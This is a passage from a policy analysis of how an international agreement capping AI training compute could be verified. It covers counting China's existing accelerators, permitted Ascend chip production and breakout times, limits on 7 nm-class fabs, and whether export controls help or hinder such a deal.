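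Electricity records could add evidence, but many factories draw steady power day and night, as data centres do. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training. Harack and colleagues think satellites and intelligence can show the rough scale of a data centre but not what its chips are computing, so inspectors need the owner's cooperation. They judge that states could not verify rules about data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort.

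Devices on the chips might eventually reduce the need for inspectors' visits. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. Huawei would also have to build them into its Ascend chips, and inspectors would have to check that it had.

### After an open withdrawal

Inspections give warning of an open breakout but can't stop it, so breakout time depends on what the agreement let the state keep.

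An agreement would first have to count the chips that already exist. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. If all of them could work together at 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, they would complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about 17 days. Scher and colleagues would let states keep their existing chips but require them to gather the chips in known places, partly so that other countries could disable them.

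If the others did disable them, the state would depend on new production, which Article VI would let the council limit. The stated aim is to allow replacement of ageing chips and modest expansion. To replace its two million H100-equivalents over five years, China would need 400,000 a year, or about 67,000 Ascend 950s a month. That is more than half the rate assumed for the start of 2027 in the surge scenarios, so even an allowance for replacement would keep much of the industry running.

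The next table shows how long it would take to make enough Ascend 950s for the 120-day runs above. Output stays at the permitted level for the first five months, because new wafers take that long, and then rises to the levels in the surge scenarios.

| Permitted output per month | Chips for 10²⁷ FLOP | Chips for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 (no reduction) | Month 3 | 17 hours |
| 67,000 (replacement only) | Month 5 | 30 hours |
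| 12,000 | Month 6 or 7 | 7 days |
| None, with plants intact | Month 6 or 7 | Month 6 |

For the larger run, cutting output by 90% gains about as much time as stopping it entirely, but only a complete stop gains more than a week for the smaller one. Even a complete stop wouldn't gain much more than half a year, because the plants could still switch from phone chips to accelerators.

A longer breakout time would require limits on the plants themselves. The parties could cap total 7 nm-class wafer capacity for all products, or cap HBM stacking tools or packaging lines. A state that had to build a new plant would need about 28 months to finish its first accelerators. The draft's production limit applies only to AI chips, so SMIC could still add 7 nm-class lines for phones, even though the draft presents the limit as a way to prevent excess capacity.

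### Do export controls help or hinder an agreement?

Supporters of export controls see them as bargaining leverage, because China has more reason to accept a limit if the alternative is a race in which it has far fewer chips. Giving China equal access first would remove that reason. Scher and Thiergart add that controls concentrate the chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part in an agreement. Barnett wants controls on manufacturing equipment for the same purpose, and would let the equipment spread only to countries likely to accept inspections later.

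Critics reply that an agreement also needs trust, which is scarcer than leverage. China has little reason to think Washington would accept a mutual limit, since the United States introduced its export controls to stay ahead rather than to prepare for such a limit. Scher and Thiergart mention that a strong American lead, protected by export controls and good security, might make cooperation unnecessary for a while. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably suspect that this was the real aim of the controls.

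The controls may also weaken the chokepoints an agreement would rely on. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while lax ones allow persistent smuggling. The model supports moderate controls, but it can't show whether today's controls are too strict, too lax, or moderate.

Both sides have a point, but the leverage from export controls may be temporary. According to CSIS, controls can "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them". An offer to lift them is worth more to China while SMIC and CXMT are short of capacity than it will be after they expand.

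Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members could buy AI chips from each other and use them under inspection. The United States could offer China foreign accelerators for monitored data centres in return for limits on China's 7 nm-class plants. Selling China lithography scanners would be a worse concession, because they would add to its production capacity for many years. But China would have to trust that the chip deliveries would continue, and its experience with export controls since 2022 gives it good reason to keep its own plants as insurance.
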